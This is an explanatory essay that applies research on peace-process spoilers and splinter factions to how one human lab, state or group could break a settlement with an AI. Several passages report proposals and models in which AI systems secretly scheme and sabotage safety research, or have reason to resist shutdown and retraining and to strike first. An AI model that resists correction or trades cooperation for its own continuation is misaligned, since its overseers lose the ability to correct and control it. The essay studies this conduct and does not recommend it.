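# Peace-process spoilers and splinter factions as a model for how a human group could break a settlement with an AI

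## What is a peace-process spoiler, and what is a settlement with an AI?

Two large parties to a war can agree to stop fighting, and a much smaller group that rejects the agreement can still restart the war. Scholars of civil war call such a group a spoiler. In Rwanda, the government and the main rebel movement signed the Arusha Accords in 1993. Hutu extremists who rejected the accords launched a genocide the following year, and more than 800,000 people died in less than three months. Such outcomes are puzzling at first because the signatories usually have more soldiers and money than the spoiler, and they stand to lose a great deal if the peace fails.

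The same puzzle could arise in a future settlement between humans and an AI. A few lawyers, philosophers and AI safety researchers have proposed that humans make agreements with AI systems whose goals differ from human ones. A single laboratory, state or militia might then be able to break such an agreement even though most other people wanted to keep it. No published work seems to apply the research on spoilers to this possibility in any detail, so the comparison is an inference, and it holds only where the two situations have the same structure.

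### Stedman's definition and typology

The political scientist Stephen John Stedman introduced the term "spoiler" to the study of civil war in a 1997 article. A later version, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000), defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Because the definition depends on what they believe, a spoiler may be mistaken about where its interests lie. The definition also requires violence, so a newspaper editor who only campaigns against a treaty is an opponent of the treaty but not a spoiler.

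Stedman sorts spoilers partly by whether they are inside or outside the agreement. An inside spoiler signs it and then fails to carry out its main obligations. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge signed the Paris accords, then refused to demobilize its soldiers and boycotted the elections. An outside spoiler never joined, because the negotiators excluded it or because it stayed away. Stedman's example is Rwanda's Committee for the Defense of the Revolution (CDR), a party of former members of the regime. Inside spoilers want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them against their adversary, so they hide their intentions, keep violence low and comply just enough to look sincere without weakening their own army. Outside spoilers, who don't need to look sincere, assassinate moderates who favour a deal, time massacres to coincide with progress in the talks, and look for allies among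 conservative officers in the army and police.

Spoilers also differ in what they want. A limited spoiler has a bounded aim, such as redress of a grievance, a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may sacrifice a great deal to get it. A total spoiler seeks exclusive power and will not revise that aim, so it signs agreements only as a tactic. A greedy spoiler expands its aims when it expects little loss or risk in pursuing them, and reduces them when it expects more.

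Placing a real movement in this scheme takes judgement, but the histories Stedman recounts suggest a candidate for each type. RENAMO, the Mozambican rebel movement, stalled on its commitments and threatened to return to war. After the United Nations met some costly demands, it joined parliamentary politics, accepted defeat in an election and disarmed, which suggests its goals were limited. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, agreed to peace in the Bicesse Accords of 1991. After losing the following year's election it took up arms again, and about 300,000 people died. That fits a greedy spoiler, because UNITA accepted peace only while it expected to gain power from it. The CDR, which answered a power-sharing accord with genocide, is about as clear a total spoiler as one could find.

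The last question in the typology is whether the leader or the followers drive the spoiling. If the leader does, a new leader may change the group's type. Stedman notes that a settlement of Zimbabwe's civil war became possible only when Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as head of government. If the followers do, winning over the leader achieves much less. President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda signed the Arusha Accords but delayed carrying them out because he feared his supporters would attack him. He and the CDR were both spoilers at the time, and pressure that moved him towards compliance emboldened the CDR.

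### The dispute over the word

Critics object that the word "spoiler" condemns a group while appearing only to describe it. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Challenges to peacebuilding*, warned that the label may serve a political agenda, either as an extension of the conflict or on behalf of an outside power, because nobody can assume that a given peace process is fair to everyone. They also thought that most actors are capable of spoiling at some phase. Some of their contributors held that a group's stance against a peace process makes it easy to identify as a spoiler, while others held that the identification mostly reflects the bias of third parties.

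Ben Shepherd of the London School of Economics went further in FCO and LSE's *The ‘Spoiler’ Concept, Conflict and Politics*, which grew out of a March 2010 seminar at Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office. He recommended using "spoiling" as a verb for behaviour that threatens a peace process, and avoiding the noun. In his view, groups that will never compromise are extremely rare, and most armed groups use spoiling as one tactic among several. RENAMO, once regarded as bandits, became a political party, a change that a fixed category would have hidden. Shepherd also suspected that diplomats sometimes use the label to avoid admitting that they have backed a flawed process. Refusing to talk to a group because of the label can then strengthen its hardliners. He still thought the concept applied to a few extremist groups at particular moments.

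Stedman originally argued that spoilers exist only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a peace agreement. Before that there are rebels, combatants and terrorists, but there is nothing for them to spoil. On this reading, "spoiler" describes a group's relation to one agreement, and the same group might accept a different one. Stedman (2008), in *Peace Processes and the Challenges of Violence*, made this clearer by defining spoilers by their opposition to "a particular peace". His typology also allows for change, since greedy spoilers adjust their aims and new leaders can alter a group's type.

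This answer deals fairly well with the complaint that "spoiler" covers every dissenter, particularly because Stedman's definition requires violence. It does less to address Shepherd's practical worry, because an official who has classed a group as a total spoiler has little reason to check again. The word is safest as shorthand for a group that is attacking a particular agreement at a particular time.

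### Why a deal usually beats fighting

A spoiler destroys a deal that the main parties wanted. The standard account of why they wanted one comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war brings losses to everyone who fights it. Whatever division of territory or power a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid those losses. Fearon therefore asks why they sometimes fail to.

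In his example, two parties are dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep it. Alternatively, each can pay $20 to fight for a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than war.

In general, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that side A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B. A expects *p* − *a* from fighting, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. That range is *a* + *b* wide, which is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a bargain. The result assumes that neither side enjoys all-or-nothing gambles and the parties can divide the prize finely enough.

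Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational parties might still fight. One is private information. If each side in the example is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They could in principle correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each gains in bargaining by seeming stronger or more determined than it is, so neither can simply take the other's word.

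The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. Suppose one side is growing stronger. While it is still weak, it would promise generous terms to avoid an attack, but nothing would compel it to honour them once it had grown. The declining side can foresee this and may prefer to fight now. Fearon also considered prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but thought this explanation weaker because parties can usually add side payments or link the dispute to other issues.

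### What a settlement with an AI might contain

A settlement with an AI would be an agreement in which humans and AI systems with different goals each keep something of value and refrain from attacking the other. The AI might receive computing power, money, legal rights, or a guarantee that nobody will delete it or retrain it to have other goals. In return, it would refrain from seizing power and perhaps do useful work.

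In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's reasoning to AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with human goals, and the ability to reason strategically. He expects both of Fearon's obstacles to be unusually severe. Humans find AI capabilities hard to measure and have no earlier human–AI wars to learn from, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. AI capabilities also tend to rise, sometimes abruptly, which makes humans the declining side in a commitment problem. Some of the obvious bargains would make matters worse. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and one that is allowed to improve itself becomes stronger, so either concession changes what each side can demand afterwards.

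Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have since proposed a remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). They argue that present law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict because it treats an AI as its developer's property. If a system shares 40 per cent of its developer's goals, the developer would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, and so has reason to shut the first system down or reprogram it. A capable system has reason to resist. In their model, each side does best by striking first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

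The obvious remedies do poorly in this model. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects to be switched off. A bare right against shutdown is hard to promise credibly as AI grows more capable, and it benefits the AI only at humans' expense. A contract of mutual non-aggression fails because nobody would be left to sue if either party broke it.

Salib and Goldstein recommend instead that AIs receive the private-law rights that corporations already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. Humans might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. No single trade would secure peace, but the prospect of many more would make attack a poor choice for both sides. This depends on humans continuing to have something worth buying, and Salib and Goldstein do not claim that the rights would solve every problem.

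Other proposals are much smaller. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. The developer would pay such a system by donating to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the system might reveal evidence of its own misalignment, point out security holes and stop sabotaging safety research, which would help humans deal with more dangerous successors. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research supposes that a deal with an AI already powerful enough to take over might require giving it a substantial share of control over the future.

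Researchers have run at least one small trial of a deal with an AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, and in one version offered a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the offer more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. However, offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to take its objection to Fish. The experiment does not show whether the model wanted the money in any ordinary sense, or whether an agreement made in one conversation would bind the same model in another.

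### From a single deal to a settlement that binds humanity

Under the Redwood Research proposal, one developer can make a promise to one model and pay for it from its own budget. If the developer cheats, it breaks a contract between two identifiable parties. A settlement between humanity and AI systems would be larger, and it would also have to restrain people who never signed it, including rival developers, foreign governments and private groups with access to the relevant machines. No company has the authority to promise their good behaviour. Salib and Goldstein's plan doesn't require anyone to sign an agreement, but it too could fail from the human side if, for example, one powerful state ignored the AIs' property rights and confiscated what they had earned. Redwood Research touches on the difficulty when it lists things that could damage human credibility, including promise-breaking in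 a tense future with several competing developers.

The bargaining account is of little help here because it treats each side as a single decision-maker. Fearon thought that leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm were very important in practice, but he left them out to concentrate on a different question. Goldstein also sets aside competition among special interests within a state. He argues that such causes of war have less to do with the party under attack, and that one can say little now about the motives of future leaders and interest groups. Treating each side as a single decision-maker is reasonable for forecasting whether two sides will fight, but it doesn't explain how a settlement can fail when neither side, taken as a whole, wants it to.

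An extension of Fearon's example shows how. Suppose the parties split the $100 evenly, so that each has $50 where war would be worth $30. One party contains a faction that receives only $1 of its $50. In a victory the faction would collect $10 of the $100, and it would bear $2 of the $20 cost of fighting. War is then worth $3 to the faction (half of $10, less $2). Returning to war would leave the faction $2 better off and its side as a whole $20 worse off. The figures are invented, but the result requires only that the faction's share of the peace be small compared with its share of a victory.

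A breach of this kind by one human laboratory, state or group, while most of the human side still wants to keep the settlement, can be called rogue defection. It doesn't fully fit Stedman's definition, which requires violence. A laboratory could break its word by deleting a model, retraining it or cutting off its computing power, and many people would not call any of these violence. Newman and Richmond's broader definition fits better because it covers violence "or other means" of disrupting a peace process. Whether the breach counts as violence may not matter much to the AI if the settlement promised that it would go on existing with its goals intact.

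## How can a small group's attack end a deal between two larger parties?

A faction that would gain from renewed war can seldom fight it alone, so it needs the larger parties to fight. One bombing or assassination rarely does enough damage to turn a good agreement into a bad one. The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argue that such attacks work by changing what one side believes about the other. Their paper *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) models this process using game theory, the mathematical study of choices in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. Their later paper *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) restates the argument in ordinary language and compares it with other uses of terrorism.

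### How an attack destroys trust

There are three players. Moderate leaders have negotiated an agreement with an opposing government. Extremists on the moderates' own side, roughly the people Stedman calls spoilers, want to wreck the agreement. The government, along with the public it answers to, has to decide whether to go ahead.

The government doesn't know what the moderates intend, so it faces a commitment problem. The Wye accord of 1998, for example, required Israel to return a further 13 per cent of the West Bank to the Palestinians. Some Israelis feared that the Palestinian Authority would take the land and then resume its struggle from a better base.

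The extremists know that the government is looking for signs of bad faith. They also have a reason to act quickly, because moderate citizens are less likely to support violence once a compromise is in place. Attacks can therefore come just as relations are improving. Iranian radicals took 52 Americans hostage in Tehran in 1979, three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, shook hands on camera with the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Kydd and Walter link the two events, arguing that the radicals acted because they thought the two countries might reconcile.

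The government can't easily observe how hard the moderates try to suppress the extremists, so it judges mainly by whether attacks happen. When one does, either the moderates tried to stop it and failed, or they could have stopped it and chose not to. If they chose not to, they will probably break other parts of the agreement too. So the government trusts them less after an attack, and if its trust falls far enough, it refuses to sign the agreement or stops carrying it out.

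Even if the government knows that extremists planted the bomb to destroy the agreement, it can still correctly reason that sincere moderates would have been more likely to stop them. A public condemnation from the moderates does little to reassure the government, since insincere moderates would issue one too.

### Why strong moderates can be a liability

*Sabotaging the Peace* concludes that extremists are more likely to derail a peace process when the targeted side believes the opposing moderates are strong than when it thinks they are weak. People expect even an honest leader to miss some attacks if that leader is weak, but when a strong leader fails to prevent one, unwillingness becomes a more plausible explanation. Kydd and Walter apply this to the Oslo years of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, when Israelis often asked whether Yasser Arafat was unable or unwilling to stop attacks.

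A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. It uses invented figures and leaves out most of Kydd and Walter's model. "Trust" is the probability the government assigns to the moderates being sincere and trying to stop attacks, and it starts at 0.7.

The government will abandon the deal if its trust in the moderates falls too low. In the earlier division of $100, each side received $50 under an even split and could expect $30 from war. Suppose the government would get only $10 if it kept the agreement and the moderates exploited it. If its trust in them is *t*, keeping the agreement is worth 50*t* + 10(1 − *t*), which is more than 30 only if *t* is above 0.5.

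Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the level of trust after an attack:

new trust = (*t* × *s*) ÷ (*t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *n*)

Here *s* is the probability that an attack succeeds when the moderates try to stop it, and *n* is the probability that it succeeds when they don't. Strong moderates who try will stop most attacks, so *s* might be 0.2 and *n* 0.8. After a successful attack, trust falls to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37, and the government abandons the agreement. Weak moderates make less difference even when they try, so *s* might be 0.6, with *n* still 0.8. Trust then falls only to 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.24), or about 0.64, and the agreement survives.

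| | Strong moderates | Weak moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance an attempt gets through if they try to stop it | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance it gets through if they do not | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trust after an attack gets through | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Trust after the government learns that an attempt failed | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Starting trust needed to survive one attack | above 0.80 | above 0.57 |

The result depends on the gap between *s* and *n*. If the moderates were powerless to stop attacks, an attempt would succeed 80 per cent of the time whatever they wanted. The government would learn nothing about them from an attack, so its trust would stay at 0.7.

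Strong moderates do stop more attempted attacks, and each failed attempt raises the government's trust in them. Weak moderates let more attacks through, and three successful attacks in a row would lower trust in them from 0.7 to just under 0.5. If the moderates are sincere and the extremists make three attempts, the agreement ends about 23 per cent of the time with strong moderates and about 22 per cent of the time with weak ones. In this example, strength makes an agreement much more fragile against one successful attack but hardly changes the risk from a short campaign, though other figures would give other results. A government that hears only about successful attacks would miss much of the evidence in the moderates' favour.

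The example also assumes that the government cares only about the moderates' intentions. But Kydd and Walter write that extremists want to show that the moderates "will not or cannot" stop terrorism, and a sincere partner who can't prevent attacks may not be worth much. If continuing attacks reduce the value of an honoured agreement from $50 to $40, while war is still worth $30, the government needs trust above 0.67 to go ahead. Its trust after an attack when the moderates are weak is only 0.64, which is too low. However, if the attacks would continue and do the same damage during a war, they reduce the value of every option by $10 and the threshold goes back to 0.5. Weakness therefore protects an agreement only to the extent that the government expects to suffer the attacks with or without a deal.

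Kydd and Walter recommend building trust and reducing what each side stands to lose if the other cheats. Suppose a guarantor promised enough protection to make a broken agreement worth $20 to the government instead of $10. The threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, and the agreement would survive an attack even with strong moderates. If outside monitors could report directly on the moderates' crackdown, the government would also have less need to infer its extent from the attacks.

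### Punishing a group or letting it punish its own

In Kydd and Walter's account, the government relies on the moderates to control their own side, and it withdraws from the whole agreement when it decides they won't. James Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains why deals are usually better than fighting, and the political scientist David Laitin had modelled both behaviours in a 1996 study of cooperation between ethnic groups.

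In their model, people meet repeatedly in pairs, sometimes within their own group and sometimes across groups, and each person can deal honestly or cheat. People know the records of others in their own group but know much less about individuals in the other. Someone cheated by a member of the other group may know little about the cheat beyond which group they belong to, which makes it hard to punish the right person.

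Fearon and Laitin found two main ways in which the groups could cooperate anyway. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In a spiral equilibrium, a dispute between two individuals spreads to their groups. The victim's group stops cooperating with every member of the culprit's group, and fear of this deters people from cheating. As long as the fear works, the groups remain at peace. In an in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence and keeps cooperating, because it expects the culprit's own group to identify and punish the culprit.

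Suppose, for illustration, that an honest meeting is worth 1 to each person, any punishment lasts ten rounds, and one meeting in five is with the other group. Under the spiral, a cheat loses the value of about two meetings, because only meetings with the other group stop. Under in-group policing, a cheat loses about eight, because their own group refuses to deal with them. The spiral would therefore deter a fraud worth 1.5 but not one worth 5, while policing would deter both. If four meetings in five were with the other group, the spiral would deter both frauds and policing only the smaller one. Policing is therefore more stable among people who depend mainly on their own group, and the spiral among people who depend heavily on the other. Policing also requires a group to find its culprits and be willing to punish them, while the spiral requires only that victims recognise which group did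 the harm.

The harm they do differs most after a mistake, such as when an honest trader's goods spoil on the way to market and the buyer takes this for fraud. With 100 people in each group, a spiral makes about 40 people miss a profitable meeting each round, or 400 over ten rounds. If one group instead wrongly punishes one of its own members, that person and their partners miss about 16 between them. Mistakes are also more common in larger groups. If people's conduct accidentally looked like cheating once in every thousand times they dealt with the other group, these 200 people would set off a spiral after about 25 rounds of peace on average. They would spend more than a quarter of their time in conflict, even if nobody cheated on purpose.

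Spoilers make the difference larger because they want a feud between the groups, whereas Fearon and Laitin's cheats want a private gain and would rather avoid one. The threat of collective punishment deters an ordinary cheat, but it gives a spoiler a way to turn one killing into a war. In-group policing removes that opportunity, provided that the spoiler's own side can punish it effectively. A boycott by neighbours would hurt a trader, but an armed faction with its own money and territory may hardly notice one.

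The two models connect when the government decides whether to continue with the deal after an attack. While it trusts the moderates, it can leave them to deal with the culprits. Once it concludes that they aren't trying to, it has little reason to hold back, and withdrawing from the deal punishes everyone on the other side. If that conclusion is wrong, it is hard to correct, because the moderates can no longer prove their sincerity by keeping an agreement that has ended.

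Extremists can also start a spiral without first destroying the government's trust in the moderates. In *Rational Extremism* (2002), the political scientist David Lake argued that extremists use terror to provoke a disproportionate response, which radicalises moderates and drives them towards the extremists. Here, people on the attackers' own side change their minds about the government. Kydd and Walter treat provocation as a separate strategy from spoiling and give the example of ETA, the Basque separatist group. For years the Spanish government responded to ETA's attacks by repressing the Basque community, which turned many Basques against the government even when they didn't condone the attacks.

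Kydd and Walter think provocation works only against governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government that refuses to harm civilians can't be provoked into it, while one willing to commit genocide may destroy the people whose support the extremists want. The best response is to pursue the attackers while harming as few other people as possible, but this can be politically difficult because voters who have suffered an attack want to see their government act, and they can't see informers' reports or shared intelligence. They cite the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's argument that democratic leaders may choose cruder measures because the public can see them.

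A single attack can damage trust on both sides. The government may trust the moderates less because they failed to prevent it, then retaliate in a way that makes the moderates' supporters trust the government less. If the government didn't retaliate, it would avoid that backlash, but it might still doubt that the moderates are sincere.

### When the moderates are divided

Both models are simplest when the moderates act as one, because the question of whether "they" tried to stop an attack then has one answer. Pearlman's *Spoiling Inside and Out*, a study of the Middle East peace process, instead treats negotiating and spoiling as ways of competing for power within one side. The idea comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, who used "nested games" to explain electoral politics in Western Europe. A politician's move may look foolish in the contest with an opposing party but make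 sense in a contest with rivals in their own party.

If Pearlman is right, a government can easily misunderstand an attack. The attackers may have been competing with a rival group for recruits, with little thought for the agreement. Kydd and Walter call this outbidding, in which groups use violence to convince their own public that they are more committed than their rivals. They note that such an attack may not be meant to wreck a treaty. It can still damage one, because the government sees that the other party failed to prevent violence, whatever the attackers intended.

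Division also changes what the government should conclude from that failure. In the example of the strong moderates, if the leaders are sincere but part of the security service ignores orders, an attempt might succeed half the time instead of a fifth of the time. A government that understands this lowers its trust from 0.7 to 0.59 after an attack and keeps the agreement. If it wrongly believes the leaders control everyone, it lowers its trust to 0.37 and abandons the agreement. Kydd and Walter's result is about perceived strength, so a leader who exaggerates their control to seem a worthwhile partner may lose more trust after the first bombing.

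A divided group can still be a bad partner. Its leaders may want the agreement but refuse to arrest hardliners whose support they need. Habyarimana similarly delayed the Arusha Accords because he feared his own supporters. Leaders may also lose office to someone who never accepted the deal. Divisions also weaken in-group policing. If the police belong to one faction and the culprits to another, an arrest can look like an attack on a rival, and enforcing the agreement may start a fight within the group.

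### When people misread an attack

The other large assumption is that people draw sensible conclusions from violence. Kydd and Walter themselves doubt this, at least when it comes to ordinary fear. They cite the political scientist John Mueller's estimate that an average American is about as likely to be a victim of terrorism as to be struck by lightning, and they advise governments not to encourage overreaction.

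People often focus on the latest evidence and neglect what they knew before when they judge probabilities. In the example, a government that forgot its earlier trust of 0.7 and started from even odds would end with trust of 0.20 after an attack if the moderates seemed strong, and 0.43 if they seemed weak. It would abandon the agreement in both cases. Perceived weakness would still limit the loss of trust, but no longer by enough to save the agreement. An angry public might do worse, since people who blame everyone on the other side equally may not care how hard its leaders tried to prevent the attack.

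Leaders who have staked their careers on a deal may make the opposite error and explain away each attack as the work of a few fanatics. Their agreement will survive more attacks, including those that a dishonest partner has deliberately allowed. A party that never reacted to attacks would keep spoilers from ending the deal, but it would also lose the ability to notice bad faith. An AI could make either mistake, though not necessarily for the same reasons as a frightened public or an ambitious minister.

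The spoiler's strategy might be even weaker against a government that reasons perfectly than the simple example suggests, because the extremists' decision to attack is also evidence. They have less reason to sabotage an agreement that their own leaders already plan to break. If they always attempt an attack when strong moderates are sincere, but only a quarter of the time when the moderates are insincere, the chance of a successful attack is 0.2 in both cases (in the second, a quarter of 0.8). The government's trust should then stay at 0.7. The Tehran hostage-taking fits this pattern if the radicals acted because they believed Bazargan really wanted better relations. The argument assumes that extremists know their own leaders' intentions better than the government does, which may be more plausible for a faction inside the movement than for one that left long ago. If they know no more than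 the government, it can't learn anything about the moderates from their decision to attack, and trust falls to 0.37 as before.

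## Why do armed movements split when their leaders make peace?

Extremists who attack a peace agreement have often belonged to the movement that signed it. A leader who compromises gives up part of what the members were fighting for, and some refuse to follow. Violence can then rise soon after the government makes a large concession. ETA killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977. Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people from 1978 to 1980.

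### When the moderates leave

In *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, Bueno de Mesquita explains how this can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. His 2005 model has a government and a terrorist movement with two factions, which differ only in how much they value defeating the government outright. While both factions are fighting, the movement's level of violence is a compromise between what each wants, weighted by its influence.

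The moderates will settle for less because victory is worth less to them, so the government can make an offer that they accept and the extremists reject. Once the moderates lay down their weapons, the extremists control the movement and no longer have to compromise with anyone inside it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the movement has 100 units of money and weapons each year. The extremists want to use 80 of them for attacks, and the moderates want to use 30. If the two factions have equal influence, the movement uses 55. If the moderates leave and the extremists keep everything, it uses 80. But the extremists usually keep less, because some donors withdraw and the moderates may take assets with them. If the extremists still use four-fifths of what remains, violence rises only if they keep more than about 69 units.

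### Why governments still make concessions

In return for its concessions, the government gets help against the militants still fighting. Former militants know the movement's members, methods and hiding places. Bueno de Mesquita's examples include the Italian informants who helped the police infiltrate left-wing terrorist groups, and the Haganah, a Jewish militia that worked with the British against the more extreme Irgun and Lehi in 1940s Palestine.

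This help also eases a commitment problem. Militants who have disarmed can't easily go back to fighting, so the government might be tempted to withdraw its concessions. But they can stop helping if it does, just as it can withdraw the concessions if they stop helping. Each side would prefer to get the other's contribution for nothing, but a side that cheats once loses that contribution for the rest of the war.

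Suppose the concessions are worth 10 a year to the former militants, and helping the government reduces that by 2. If they help, they gain 8 a year until one side wins the war. If they take the concessions and don't help, they gain 10 once and nothing afterwards. When the war has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, helping is worth 40 in total (8 ÷ 0.2), so they help. When the chance is 90 per cent, helping is worth a little under 9, so they don't. The government makes a similar calculation, which limits how much it can credibly promise.

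The bargain therefore depends on some faction continuing to fight. If every faction accepted the offer, the government would no longer need their help and would break its word, so a complete peace is impossible in this model. This conclusion is too strong for most real conflicts, because the model leaves out courts, voters and foreign guarantors, any of which might hold a government to its promises. Where those are weak, moderates who rely on their usefulness to the government could still have a reason not to finish off the extremists. The government in Kydd and Walter's model would probably take a half-hearted crackdown as a sign that the moderates meant to cheat, even though they might only be afraid that the government would break its promises.

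Bueno de Mesquita concludes that concessions tend to make a conflict more violent but shorter, as long as the extremists don't lose too many of their resources. The government doesn't necessarily win the shorter war, because the extra violence also raises the extremists' chance of winning in any given year.

He tested part of this argument on Palestinian attacks. If extremists attack mainly to wreck agreements, as Kydd and Walter suggest, violence should cluster around negotiations and elections. If control of the movement has passed to more militant people, violence should stay high at other times too. From September 1993 to September 2000, attacks killed an average of 4.6 people a month around such events and 4.5 in other months. Sabotage of particular agreements therefore can't easily explain all of the violence. The comparison is weaker evidence for his own explanation, because disappointment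 with the accords could also have kept violence high.

### Winning a contest inside the movement

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a faction's attitude to a deal depends on how much it wants to defeat the government. Pearlman thinks its position among its rivals can matter as much. Leaders of the dominant faction expect to represent the whole movement in talks, which brings them recognition, money and jobs to hand out. Weaker factions expect to lose influence and may find violence the best way to force the leaders to take notice. She expects this rivalry to affect factions' behaviour most in movements with no accepted rules about who may speak for everyone.

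Her earlier case is the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), a coalition of factions led by Arafat's Fatah movement, as it moved gradually towards diplomacy after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. A small Marxist faction, the Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine (DFLP), was the first to endorse an interim settlement limited to the occupied territories. Yet in 1974 it attacked a school in the Israeli town of Ma'alot. Its military commander explained that some of the DFLP's leaders wanted to deflect accusations of treason. The attack made little sense as a way to win concessions from Israel, but it helped the DFLP against its Palestinian rivals, and Libya rewarded it with $1 million a month.

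During the Oslo process of the 1990s, by contrast, the DFLP and another Marxist faction, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, opposed the accords but did not mount a campaign to spoil them. Pearlman argues that this was because the Popular Front depended on money Arafat controlled, both factions needed their standing in the PLO, and neither could hope to outdo the Islamists in attracting opponents of Oslo. Hamas, an Islamist movement with its own funds and supporters outside the PLO, had much less to lose by defying Arafat.

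This contrast is the best evidence for her argument, because if hostility to the agreement were enough to cause attacks, we would expect them from all of these groups. It isn't conclusive, though, because the Marxist factions may have been too weak to sustain a campaign even if they had wanted one. They had lost their Soviet backer, and the DFLP had itself split.

### Money, fear and local commanders

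Factions can also agree on the terms of a peace and fall out over who benefits. In Mali, the leader of the Popular Movement for the Liberation of Azawad kept the rewards of a settlement to himself, and his movement broke into several factions. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020), in *Fueling Factionalism?*, collect many cases of this kind and cite research by Plank, who found splits more likely when leaders monopolise the posts and payments, or when the government fails to deliver on the issue that caused the war. Peace can also end a commander's income from the war economy. Lidow, whom they also cite, found that outside funding for a movement's leader reduces the risk of a split, while resources that fighters can loot increase it.

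Disagreements over aims are easier to ignore during a war than during talks, when leaders have to write their demands down. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, has preferred to postpone ideological debates until after independence for fear of dividing its members. In the Philippines, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) lost a faction in 2011 because its leaders were negotiating for autonomy rather than independence. The MILF had begun as a splinter of an older movement that signed an autonomy agreement in 1976.

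Fear gives some fighters a reason to stay armed, whatever they think of the terms. *Either with us or against us* (2026) documents selective violence against demobilised rebels when their movements fragment. A fighter who expects a split may therefore feel safer keeping a weapon, and if many think this way, a split becomes more likely. Commanders who expect prosecution for wartime crimes also have a reason to stay armed, particularly if an amnesty covers their soldiers but not them.

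Field commanders who resent a peace agreement can sometimes take their troops with them when they reject it. A movement that fights across a large territory usually delegates authority to regional commanders, who may have their own troops and sources of money. *Disaggregating rebellion* (2025) notes that existing research treats mid-level commanders as central to peace, whether as its leaders or as spoilers. If the movement's leader can neither persuade nor compel these commanders, a signed agreement may bind only the headquarters.

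In *The Strategic Behavior of Rebel Leaders*, a 2025 conference paper based on interviews and historical data from Myanmar, Robinson argues that rebel leaders use their control over resources, decisions and the structure of the group to stop subordinates from leaving. A change of leader disrupts that control, and groups in Myanmar were more likely to split in years when their leader changed.

Peace talks can also make it easier for a faction to break away, because they often bring a pause in the fighting. A small group that breaks away in wartime is exposed to attack by both the government and its former comrades, and Duursma and Fliervoet cite research by Mahoney showing that splinter groups often collapse early. A truce gives them time to organise. Drawing on a failed peace process in Uganda, Johnson argues in *Causal Pathways of Rebel Defection from Negotiated Settlements* that a rebel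 group outside the agreement can make leaving easier still, because a dissatisfied faction can join forces with it instead of having to survive alone.

### Do negotiations cause splits?

Comparative studies mostly find that movements split more often when they negotiate. In *Rebellion, mediation, and group change*, Lounsbery and Cook (2011) examined all civil conflicts from 1945 to 1999 and found that changes in rebel groups were significantly more likely with mediation. Duursma and Fliervoet put the increase at about 99 per cent.

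They also think the measurement was poor. Lounsbery and Cook inferred a split whenever a new rebel group appeared beside an existing one, but most new groups are not splinters. In *The rise of rebel contenders*, Fjelde and Nilsson (2018) report that only 59 of the 149 groups that emerged during civil wars between 1975 and 2013 had split from another group. They too found that negotiations raised the risk of fragmentation, as did democratic concessions by the government. Movements built on ethnic networks or a leftist ideology fragmented less.

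Splits are also hard to date because conflict datasets usually record a splinter only when it starts fighting. Duursma and Fliervoet instead looked up when each one broke away. Only 14 of the 53 splits took place in the year the new group entered the standard conflict data, and the average delay was 3.4 years. Researchers who used the later date could easily miss the talks that preceded a split.

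Their main analysis covers 1,818 observations from 1975 to 2011, each representing one government and one rebel group in a year of active fighting. Other things being equal, the chance of a split was 0.5 per cent in a year without peace talks and 3.3 per cent in a year with them. Splits were rare even during talks, but the risk recurs each year that talks continue.

The chance of a split varied with the stage of the talks. It was 0.7 per cent in years without a peace process, 2.9 per cent in years when the parties signed an agreement, and 11.6 per cent in years when negotiations continued without producing one. Duursma and Fliervoet found no significant increase while the parties were implementing an agreement. These estimates are fragile because only 29 of the splits happened in years of active fighting.

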